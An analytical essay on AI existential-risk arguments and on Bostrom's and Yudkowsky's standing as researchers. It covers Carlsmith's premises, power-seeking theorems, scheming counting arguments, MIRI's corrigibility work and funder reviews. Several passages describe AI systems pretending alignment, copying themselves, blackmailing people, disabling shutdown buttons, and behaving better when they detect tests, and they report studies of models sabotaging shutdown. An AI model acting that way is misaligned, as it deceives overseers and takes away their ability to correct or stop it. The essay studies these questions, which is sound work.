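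Machine-learning researchers are best placed to judge whether such systems are feasible. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress and told readers with different forecasts to use their own numbers. Anyone who does so today will probably choose a higher number, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

The premise about incentives requires knowledge of both engineering and economics. Carlsmith says that if people can only make flammable tables, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safer ones. An economist can estimate the demand for automated research or management, but whether those jobs require a system that plans is an engineering question. Carlsmith's remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that they don't, and that companies will use collections of specialised programs instead.

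Carlsmith is fairly sure that it will be hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. Developers might get a long way by penalising power-seeking whenever they observe it in training, and ordinary testing should catch many failures before release. A system could defeat the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody noticed the pretence. How often training produces such a system is a question about machine learning. Whether a capable agent would have a reason to pretend is a question for decision theory. Detecting the pretence resembles security work, because the defender has to expect an opponent who adapts.

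After deployment, much depends on how people behave. Companies and governments have good reasons to avoid losing a trillion dollars, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give some warning. But he doubts that countries will coordinate well, citing climate change, and he expects the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest.

Whether a very expensive disaster leads to permanent disempowerment depends on whether people can correct their mistakes. Carlsmith points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But a misaligned system might copy itself, pay or blackmail people to help it, and behave well until detection no longer mattered. Experience of training neural networks is little help in predicting how a government would respond, but a historian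 of nuclear accidents would know something relevant.

The sixth premise is that this outcome would be a catastrophe. Somebody might accept the other five and deny this one, perhaps because the AI systems would be conscious and build a good future of their own. Carlsmith gives it a probability of 95% but admits that he hasn't thought about it much. It's the only premise on which a moral philosopher has a clear professional advantage.

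Some of these premises are easier to study when restated. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's premises with related claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test present models for this knowledge, but nobody can yet test by experiment whether humanity would recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

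### A disagreement about one premise

Suppose a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher accept five of Carlsmith's figures and differ only about the difficulty of alignment. The shared figures multiply to about 12.8%. The researcher has seen training remove many kinds of bad behaviour and gives the disputed premise a probability of 10%, so her overall estimate is 1.3%. The philosopher finds the general reasons for an agent to seek power compelling and gives the premise 80%, so his overall estimate is 10.3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of eight, though they agree about economics, politics and ethics.

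The researcher's experience is relevant here, so a reader has some reason to give the researcher's view extra weight. That reason would disappear if the two differed only about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because skill at training models has no bearing on that question. The answer still affects the overall estimate, since lowering Carlsmith's probability for that step from 95% to 50% reduces his total from 5.1% to 2.7%.

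Multiplying the probabilities also means that a high estimate can require knowledge of more subjects than a low one. A person who is confident that one premise is false can reach a very low total, so knowledge of one subject may be enough. To reach 95% by multiplying, a person would need to average about 99% on all six premises, and hardly anyone knows enough about all six subjects to be that sure.

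Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is close to 100%, rejects this method. He argues that people who split a claim into many stages give each a moderate probability and end up with a product that is too low, an error he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and recalculated with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. He still got about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to the longer version. He also says that his figure is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he describes, because it could happen with one of the premises false.

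In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety needed four separate successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity would get there only 41% of the time. Under this framing, the optimist needs to be right about many subjects at once. Both framings are arithmetically sound. Carlsmith's fits if the world is safe unless several things fail, and Lifland's fits if it is unsafe until people fix it, which is part of what people dispute.

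Carlsmith's numbers are also unstable. His total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to cover the subjects outside his training, and thanks machine-learning researchers such as Paul Christiano and Jared Kaplan, as well as Yudkowsky, for comments. Working at an AI company has not obviously settled his views. When he joined Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than what he took to be the median view there.

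### The orthogonality thesis

Two claims from philosophy and theory support the middle of Carlsmith's argument. One is about which goals an intelligent system could have, and the other is about what it would do to achieve them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A very intelligent machine's only goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

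Bostrom first appeals to David Hume to answer the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is worthwhile and still only want to count sand. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be an excellent planner without being able to grasp them, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires only planning ability.

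Bostrom treats an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit the same way. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

Philosophers are the right people to assess this reasoning, but its conclusion is weak. Bostrom says in a note that the conclusion concerns logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. It also doesn't establish how often engineers would produce a bad goal by accident. The thesis would still be true if high intelligence and decent goals usually went together in systems that people actually train, perhaps because those systems learn from human writing. It contradicts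 the claim that a superintelligence would have to be wise and kind. It has no bearing on whether present training methods tend to produce fairly kind systems, which is a question about machine learning.

### Instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorem

Instrumental convergence, the claim about means, holds that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and keep that goal. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom accepted the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He observes that most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, and that nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

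Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because part of its goal takes too much memory to store. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any particular copy. So the thesis describes what would be useful to most agents in most situations, and a given system might be an exception.

Critics have long suspected that the idea that AI would seek power comes from imagining machines as people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Yann LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among those who raise this possibility. The paper examines how much of the idea holds mathematically, without assuming human instincts. Turner and colleagues presented the result in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the conferences on AI Impacts' list.

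They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. The model consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

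A small example shows why most rewards favour staying switched on. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would accept shutdown in those six cases and avoid it in the other 18. It doesn't need a drive to survive to behave this way, because three of the four states that could have the highest reward are reachable only if it stays on.

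The main theorem extends this reasoning to larger environments. If relabelling the states can turn one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, then for any reward function, at least half of its shuffled versions make it optimal to end up in the larger set, counting ties. Shutdown is usually a single outcome from which nothing else is reachable, so most shuffled rewards favour avoiding it. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guarantee from a half to three-quarters in an example with four such outcomes. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

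Turner and colleagues also give a formula for power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, when it values each later step at γ times the one before. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets regardless of what it does next. E is the average over many reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on a fixed scale. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

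The assumptions are strict. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see exactly which state it is in, and its policy is optimal, whereas real trained systems have partial information and rarely find the best policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" here means most shuffled reward functions, with each counted equally, but engineers try to choose rewards that produce good behaviour rather than picking them at random.

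Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also found environments in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. Their theorem does answer the objection that the idea depends on treating machines as people. LeCun can still reply that designers will choose reward functions that make a machine accept shutdown. Judging that reply requires knowing how well training instils the goals designers choose.

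### Counting arguments and what training selects

A dispute that began in 2024 depends on that kind of knowledge. In a separate report, Carlsmith discussed "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting scheming is that it is compatible with many more goals than sincerely doing what the trainers want, which requires a fairly specific goal. Behaving well during training would serve nearly any long-term plan, so a schemer could want almost anything. Other things equal, training should therefore be more likely to produce a schemer.

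In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody, applying the same reasoning to a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 examples. An astronomical number of functions get those 992 right, and almost all of them give nonsense on the rest. The trained networks generalise to sums they have not seen, although the counting argument implies that training should nearly always produce one of the useless functions.

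Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the useless functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Many of these bad solutions lie close to good ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

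Belrose and Pope object on philosophical grounds that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person could list two outcomes for any event, that it happens and that it doesn't, and conclude that everything has a 50% chance. They cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who reports that the most common response to such paradoxes is to reject the principle. They also draw on Daniel Dennett and Alex Rosenberg to argue that goals are a way of describing behaviour and need not exist inside a system. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less.

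The best reply to Belrose and Pope is that training does generalise, but they counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, one of those who defended a corrected version of the counting argument, would count settings of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) instead of the functions it computes. In a tiny network with ten on-off switches, a simple rule might fix three and leave seven free, so 128 settings would produce it. A complicated rule that fixes eight would have only four settings. A random choice of settings would therefore favour the simple rule by 32 to 1. A rule for addition is much simpler than a huge table of unrelated answers, so the corrected count implies that networks will learn to add.

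It is less clear whether the corrected count still predicts scheming. One commenter on the essay argued that it does, because "helpfulness" is a single goal, while a capable system with any of a very long list of other goals could also give the right answers in training. A sceptic cited an experiment in which a video-game agent was supposed to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in about 2% of training episodes, the agent learned to collect it, even though countless strange goals also fitted the new training data. The defender replied that such agents are far too simple to scheme, so their good behaviour is little evidence about systems that could.

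Belrose and Pope defeated the simple version of the argument. Their addition example gives a clear reason to distrust any count that ignores how training works, and a philosopher who knew nothing about neural networks probably wouldn't have thought of it. But the figure of 0.1% needs more support than they give, because refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that scheming is rare. They offer reasons to think that networks are biased against it, such as a tendency to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but they describe these only briefly and promise a fuller treatment later.

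Even if they are right, Carlsmith's probability for his alignment premise would not fall to 0.1%, because he lists other ways for a dangerous system to reach the market, including overconfident managers and competition between companies. If ruling out deception halved that probability from 40% to 20%, his overall estimate of existential risk would drop from 5.1% to 2.6%.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the inference with an explicit condition: most possibilities are bad, so a bad one is likely unless there is good reason to think that training selects strongly for the good ones. This makes the disagreement mostly about what training selects, which people who train models can investigate.

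### Applying the same rule to critics

Allowing only people who do technical machine-learning work to speak about existential risk would exclude Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also many people who think the risk is exaggerated. Pinker is a psychologist. Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of talk about AI extinction, is a linguist at the University of Washington, and much of her technical work concerns grammars that linguists write by hand. Many who say that extinction scenarios distract from discrimination and surveillance are social scientists or lawyers.

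People seldom apply the rule about technical expertise to their own side. Someone who dismisses Bostrom because he has never trained a model, but then quotes Pinker, is using the rule only against a conclusion they dislike. So is someone who says Pinker doesn't understand AI but then relies on Bostrom. A looser rule that admits anyone who has published a serious argument would include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Pinker and Bender.

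Critics of the argument also need the philosophical knowledge that the strict rule excludes. Belrose and Pope would qualify as machine-learning researchers, but much of their essay depends on philosophers' work on probability and the nature of goals. A reader who rejected philosophers' work would have to discard a good part of the case against expecting AI systems to scheme.

A fairer test is what each person knows about the premise in question. Bender's knowledge of language is relevant to what language models can do, and therefore to whether the systems in Carlsmith's argument are feasible. Pinker has studied how intelligence and motives fit together in humans, which is relevant to how independent the two can be in a machine, though human minds are only one example. Social scientists who study regulation know more than LeCun or Hinton about whether governments would act after a first disaster.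 Bostrom is better qualified to judge the orthogonality thesis than to judge how often present training methods produce bad goals.

This approach doesn't produce a single list of experts, and somebody still has to combine the answers into a view of the whole risk. Carlsmith did this as a philosopher, and LeCun does it when he says the risk is negligible. Neither has professional training in all the subjects involved.

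## What Bostrom and Yudkowsky have published and how it was judged

Of the five everyday tests of who is an AI researcher, Bostrom and Yudkowsky do badly on those that measure technical machine-learning work. They do better on recognition, but they are mostly recognized as something other than machine-learning researchers.

| Test | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Partly: he studied AI as an undergraduate, but his doctorate is in philosophy | No: he has no degree |
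| Employer | Only loosely: he worked at Oxford, as a philosopher | Only if MIRI counts, and he co-founded it |
| Publication venue | No: he publishes mostly in philosophy and policy journals | Barely: he has co-written papers for workshops at AAAI |
| Method | No: he uses argument and some mathematical models | No: he uses argument and some mathematical theory |
| Recognition by peers | Yes, as a philosopher whose ideas AI researchers discuss | Yes among alignment researchers, much less elsewhere |

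### Education and posts

Bostrom's training extends beyond philosophy. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the subjects of his first degree, at Gothenburg, as philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence. He took a master's degree in philosophy and physics at Stockholm, then studied astrophysics and general relativity at King's College London, where he also wrote an MSc thesis in computational neuroscience. He received his doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000.

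The thesis is probably the closest Bostrom came to machine learning. Computational neuroscientists build mathematical models of how brains process information, and in the 1990s many of them shared ideas and conferences with people who worked on artificial neural networks. In 2000 he also published a two-page item in *Consciousness and Cognition* on how a brain might store complex representations in long-term memory. So he has some technical knowledge. But AI as taught in 1993 was a very different subject, and the degree is little help in judging how a present-day language model will behave.

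Yudkowsky left school early because of chronic health problems and attended neither high school nor college. He taught himself mathematics and computer science. Requiring a degree would exclude him, but it would also exclude Olah, whose standing as a machine-learning researcher nobody disputes.

Bostrom lectured at Yale for two years before moving to Oxford in 2003 on a British Academy fellowship. He was a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2008 to 2024, while also running the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford's well-known machine-learning researchers work in other departments. Bostrom's position was a little closer to AI research than Dreyfus's at MIT, because his institute employed people who worked on formal problems in AI safety, including Stuart Armstrong, who wrote papers with both Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

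Yudkowsky has spent his career at MIRI, which he co-founded. The employer test is useful because someone who knows the field has usually compared a candidate with others before hiring them, and Yudkowsky did not go through that comparison. Donors have provided some of the missing scrutiny, and one of the largest commissioned detailed reviews of MIRI's papers.

### Books, journals and workshops

Bostrom lists 57 journal papers, though a few are working papers. The papers appeared in philosophy journals such as *Mind* and the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Global Policy*, and in *Minds and Machines*, which covers the philosophy of AI. None appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the only journal among AI Impacts' six venues. Judging by the titles, roughly a quarter of the papers are about AI. Many of the others concern probability puzzles, human enhancement or the possibility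 that people live in a computer simulation.

Bostrom claims more than 31,000 academic citations, a very large number for a philosopher. The total is not a good measure of his standing in AI, because it includes citations of his work on bioethics and the simulation argument.

Some of this work is mathematical. In "Racing to the Precipice", Bostrom, Armstrong and Carl Shulman model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They find that adding teams can increase the danger. They also find that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. An economist could check the model and dispute its assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. Bostrom's University of Oxford staff profile, *Professor Nick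 Bostrom*, also credits him with the first mathematically explicit theory of observation selection effects, which concern evidence that people could gather only because they exist. Neither the model nor the theory involves a system that learns from data.

Yudkowsky has published much less academic work, mainly book chapters and workshop papers. Many alignment researchers first met his ideas on LessWrong, the site he founded in 2009, or in MIRI's ebook of more than 300 of his blog posts. His most influential chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), appeared in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, and the two later co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI. An editor who invites a chapter from someone whose views he knows provides a weaker check than an anonymous referee.

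AAAI is one of AI Impacts' six venues, but Yudkowsky's papers there appeared at workshops, smaller meetings attached to the conference whose organisers often accept work in progress that the main conference would turn down. The paper on programs that read each other's source code appeared at a 2014 workshop on interaction between agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports that *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, was accepted for the 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. Yudkowsky is the third-named author of both papers, and neither author list shows who contributed what.

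The best evidence that people outside Yudkowsky's circle have recognised his work is in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The 2009 edition discusses his 2008 proposal that designers should build friendliness towards people into an AI from the start. He also said designers should expect that their design may be flawed and that the AI will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig restate this as the problem of designing checks and balances that keep working as the system changes. They also question whether the runaway self-improvement that worried him would happen, since some problems may be so hard to compute that greater intelligence helps little.

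Russell and Norvig, two leading AI researchers, thought the proposal worth teaching to undergraduates years before AI risk became a popular subject. Russell later praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the publisher used his comment to promote it. But Russell and Norvig's textbook also discusses outsiders such as Dreyfus, and nobody takes that to mean that he was an AI researcher.

### The shutdown button

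MIRI's formal work is hard to classify without an example. The paper *Corrigibility* is a good one because its mathematics is simple and it reports a failure.

The idea behind it came from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a hypothetical guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would then have a reason to take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed compensating the AI so exactly that it would not care whether anyone gave the order to detonate.

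Soares and colleagues apply this to a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises expected utility, which means it assigns a number to each outcome, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total.

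Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if the programmers leave the button alone, because it can then finish its work, and 2 if they press it. The agent assigns a 50% probability to a press. It could also disable the button, which would take 1 unit of effort.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Compensation of 8 after a press | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

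Without compensation, the agent disables the button, and it would give up anything less than 4 units to do so. The programmers might try to prevent this by offering a large reward for shutdown. But if a press were worth 15 units, the agent would expect 12.5 from waiting and 14 from giving up 1 unit to guarantee a press. An agent that could not reach the button might do something alarming so that the programmers would press it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, when an agent can influence the programmers, too small a reward for shutdown makes it resist a press and too large a reward makes it seek one.

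Compensation of exactly 8 makes the two outcomes equally good, so the agent has no reason to spend anything on changing the odds. The general formula for the compensation is:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here, a is the agent's first action, U_N measures how well its normal work goes, and U_S measures how well it shuts down. E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8. The compensation has to be recalculated for each action because the agent's prospects change. If luck raised the value of its work to 100, compensation of 8 would leave it with only 10 after the button was pressed, so it would resist again unless the compensation rose to 98.

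An agent with this compensation does shut down when somebody presses the button, but it won't give up any value to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and it would lose 0.1 units of value by making them stop when the button is pressed. If the agent skips this step, the machines will keep running after a shutdown, which lowers the value of a press from 2 to −100. The compensation then rises from 8 to 110, so the agent still gets 10. If it includes the step, it gets 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore skips the step, however much damage the machines might cause.

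The agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose its work will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the work is worth 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. It acts as if pressing the button could prevent bad luck.

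Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the agent's expectations might fix this second fault, but that the problem with the construction machines was more fundamental. They also had no good definition of shutting down. An agent that immediately stops controlling a crane may endanger the people below, while one that has to dismantle a half-finished building needs to keep parts of itself running for days.

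Soares and colleagues had already considered simpler remedies. One is to penalise deception. An agent that would benefit from misleading its programmers would then look for a method that the programmers' definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail. Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal so that it will learn from people. This does not help if the agent's way of resolving that uncertainty is flawed. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

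The philosopher Goldstein (2024) continues the discussion in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, which proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein accepts that this is a challenge but argues it is less serious than they thought.

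Like the earlier paper on programs that read each other's source code, *Corrigibility* is technical work but not machine learning. It shows exactly why an attractive solution fails, which is difficult to do in ordinary prose. It is limited as a guide to present systems because engineers don't write down a language model's utility function, and so have no obvious place to add the 8.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

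In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to give MIRI, whose research it found hard to assess. Few people outside MIRI had the right background, and the work did not fit neatly into any academic field. So Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results and had experts review them.

Four of the five papers were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that mathematics already settles. For example, nobody has calculated the 10^100th digit of pi, so it is reasonable to give a probability of about one in ten that it is a 7, although standard probability theory would require a probability of 0 or 1. The fifth was about computer systems that reason about their own proofs.

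Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer-science professors and one graduate student were the outside reviewers. The fifth result was still confidential, and Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

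The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In discussion with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the combined output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Every leading AI system of the past decade has been built with deep learning, so their judgement looks good so far.

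The individual reviews varied more than that summary suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started immediately on a project like the one about self-reasoning proof systems, and thought the paper exceptionally well written. An adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but saw little value in it as safety research because they doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems.

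Another outside reviewer was much harsher about a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The paper's algorithm takes double-exponential time. If that means 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, the algorithm needs about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and about 18 quintillion when n is 6, so it is impractical for all but very small n. The reviewer had looked at a few other MIRI papers, though not carefully, and wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities." The reviewer added that the remark deserved a huge grain of salt and that the general area was exciting.

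In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He considered even an impossibly slow algorithm progress, because the existing ideal theories of prediction cannot run on any computer. He said MIRI chose questions that suited neither the standard methods of computer science nor an academic career, because other people were unlikely to work on them. He also agreed with some of the criticism, conceding that neither of two papers under review was compelling by itself.

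MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work. If this is right, the unfavourable reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. But a group doing bad research could make the same prediction, and it would come true. The reviewers were about as sympathetic as outside experts could be. Open Philanthropy shared many of MIRI's values and considered AI risk an outstanding cause, and Christiano had co-written a paper with Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy's doubts therefore count for more than the same doubts from people who thought the whole subject silly.

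The review is less informative about Yudkowsky himself, who is not a named author of any of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. Every item came from the most theoretical part of MIRI's programme. *Corrigibility* was outside that part, and the advisers thought its topic more promising than the ones they reviewed.

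Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave the grant partly because MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others did. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. It was also concerned that only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

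### Logical induction and the larger grant

The confidential result became the paper "Logical Induction", which Yudkowsky did not co-author. One of MIRI's earlier methods kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so two claims known to exclude each other never had probabilities adding up to more than 1. Another learned from patterns, so after seeing many digits of pi it assigned equal probability to each possible value of a distant digit. The simplest versions of the two could not be combined. The paper's algorithm did both by setting probabilities like market prices and adjusting them so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from the mistakes.

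In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. It did so mainly because a machine-learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic. By 2017 it had also made other grants in AI safety and was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement.

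Open Philanthropy changed its mind less than one might guess from the sum. It was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now believed more firmly that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a great success, but the evidence that machine-learning researchers accepted MIRI's work as good research is one excellent review, set against a mostly unenthusiastic group.

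### From technical research to policy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that during 2023 it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication, though it continued some technical research. It had concluded that continued AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and it called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems much better. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for the general public.

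Critics can take this change as a sign that the theoretical programme failed, as most of Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected. MIRI can answer that the problem was as hard as it had always said and that AI companies moved faster than theory could. Both explanations fit what happened, and both could be true. Because of the change, Yudkowsky's claim to be an AI researcher rests mainly on work from before 2023, and in recent interviews he speaks mostly as an advocate.

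### Encyclopedia and press labels

In November 2026, Wikipedia's editors described Yudkowsky as an artificial intelligence researcher and a writer on decision theory and ethics. They cited four press articles for the word "researcher", all from the spring of 2023, when his call in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs had made him newsworthy.

The citations give weaker support than their number suggests. *Vice* called Yudkowsky an "AI Theorist" in its headline. *The New Yorker* described him as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which matches his job title but doesn't specify what kind of research he does. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow published sources rather than assess a person's work themselves, so their label shows that journalists use the word but isn't independent evidence that he meets any criterion. Journalists may also look him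 up on Wikipedia and repeat the label in their own articles.

Other websites call him a decision theorist or a computer scientist. "Decision theorist" is fair for part of his work, because he and Soares developed a theory of rational choice for agents whose decisions other agents can predict, and philosophers have debated it. "Computer scientist" is harder to defend, because most readers will assume he has a degree or a body of research in computer science. "AI theorist" fits best because it describes his subject and method without implying that he trains models.

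Bostrom's case is easier because he accurately describes himself as a philosopher with a background in several other subjects, including AI. A newspaper that calls him an "AI researcher" claims more for him than he claims for himself.

### Ideas that machine-learning researchers took up

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas have become more a part of machine learning than either man has. Both developed some of these ideas with other people or took them from predecessors such as Omohundro, so the account below traces the ideas' influence, which is easier to establish than who had them first.

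Researchers now try to measure instrumental convergence. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for it and examines whether language models trained directly by reinforcement learning show it more than models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself without being asked to. The title refers to Bostrom's imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

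Corrigibility quickly reached a leading conference, IJCAI, where Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley presented a model in 2017 in which a robot is unsure what a person wants. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot takes this as evidence that its plan is probably bad, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the model in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He splits the agent's utility into five parts and ranks them strictly, so that no gain in the task can make up for a loss in deference to people or in access to the off switch. His guarantees are theorems about a model, however, and engineers still have to find a way to train a real system to have those priorities.

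In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested whether existing models allow themselves to be switched off. They gave models a simple task and warned them that the computer would shut down before the task was finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when told not to interfere, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction. This behaviour resembles that of the agent that disables its button to finish its work, but it could also be a by-product of training that rewards models for completing tasks and gives them little practice in stopping.

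Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the point at which a scheming AI becomes strong enough to stop behaving well and pursue its own goals. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a related problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by training models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made them behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

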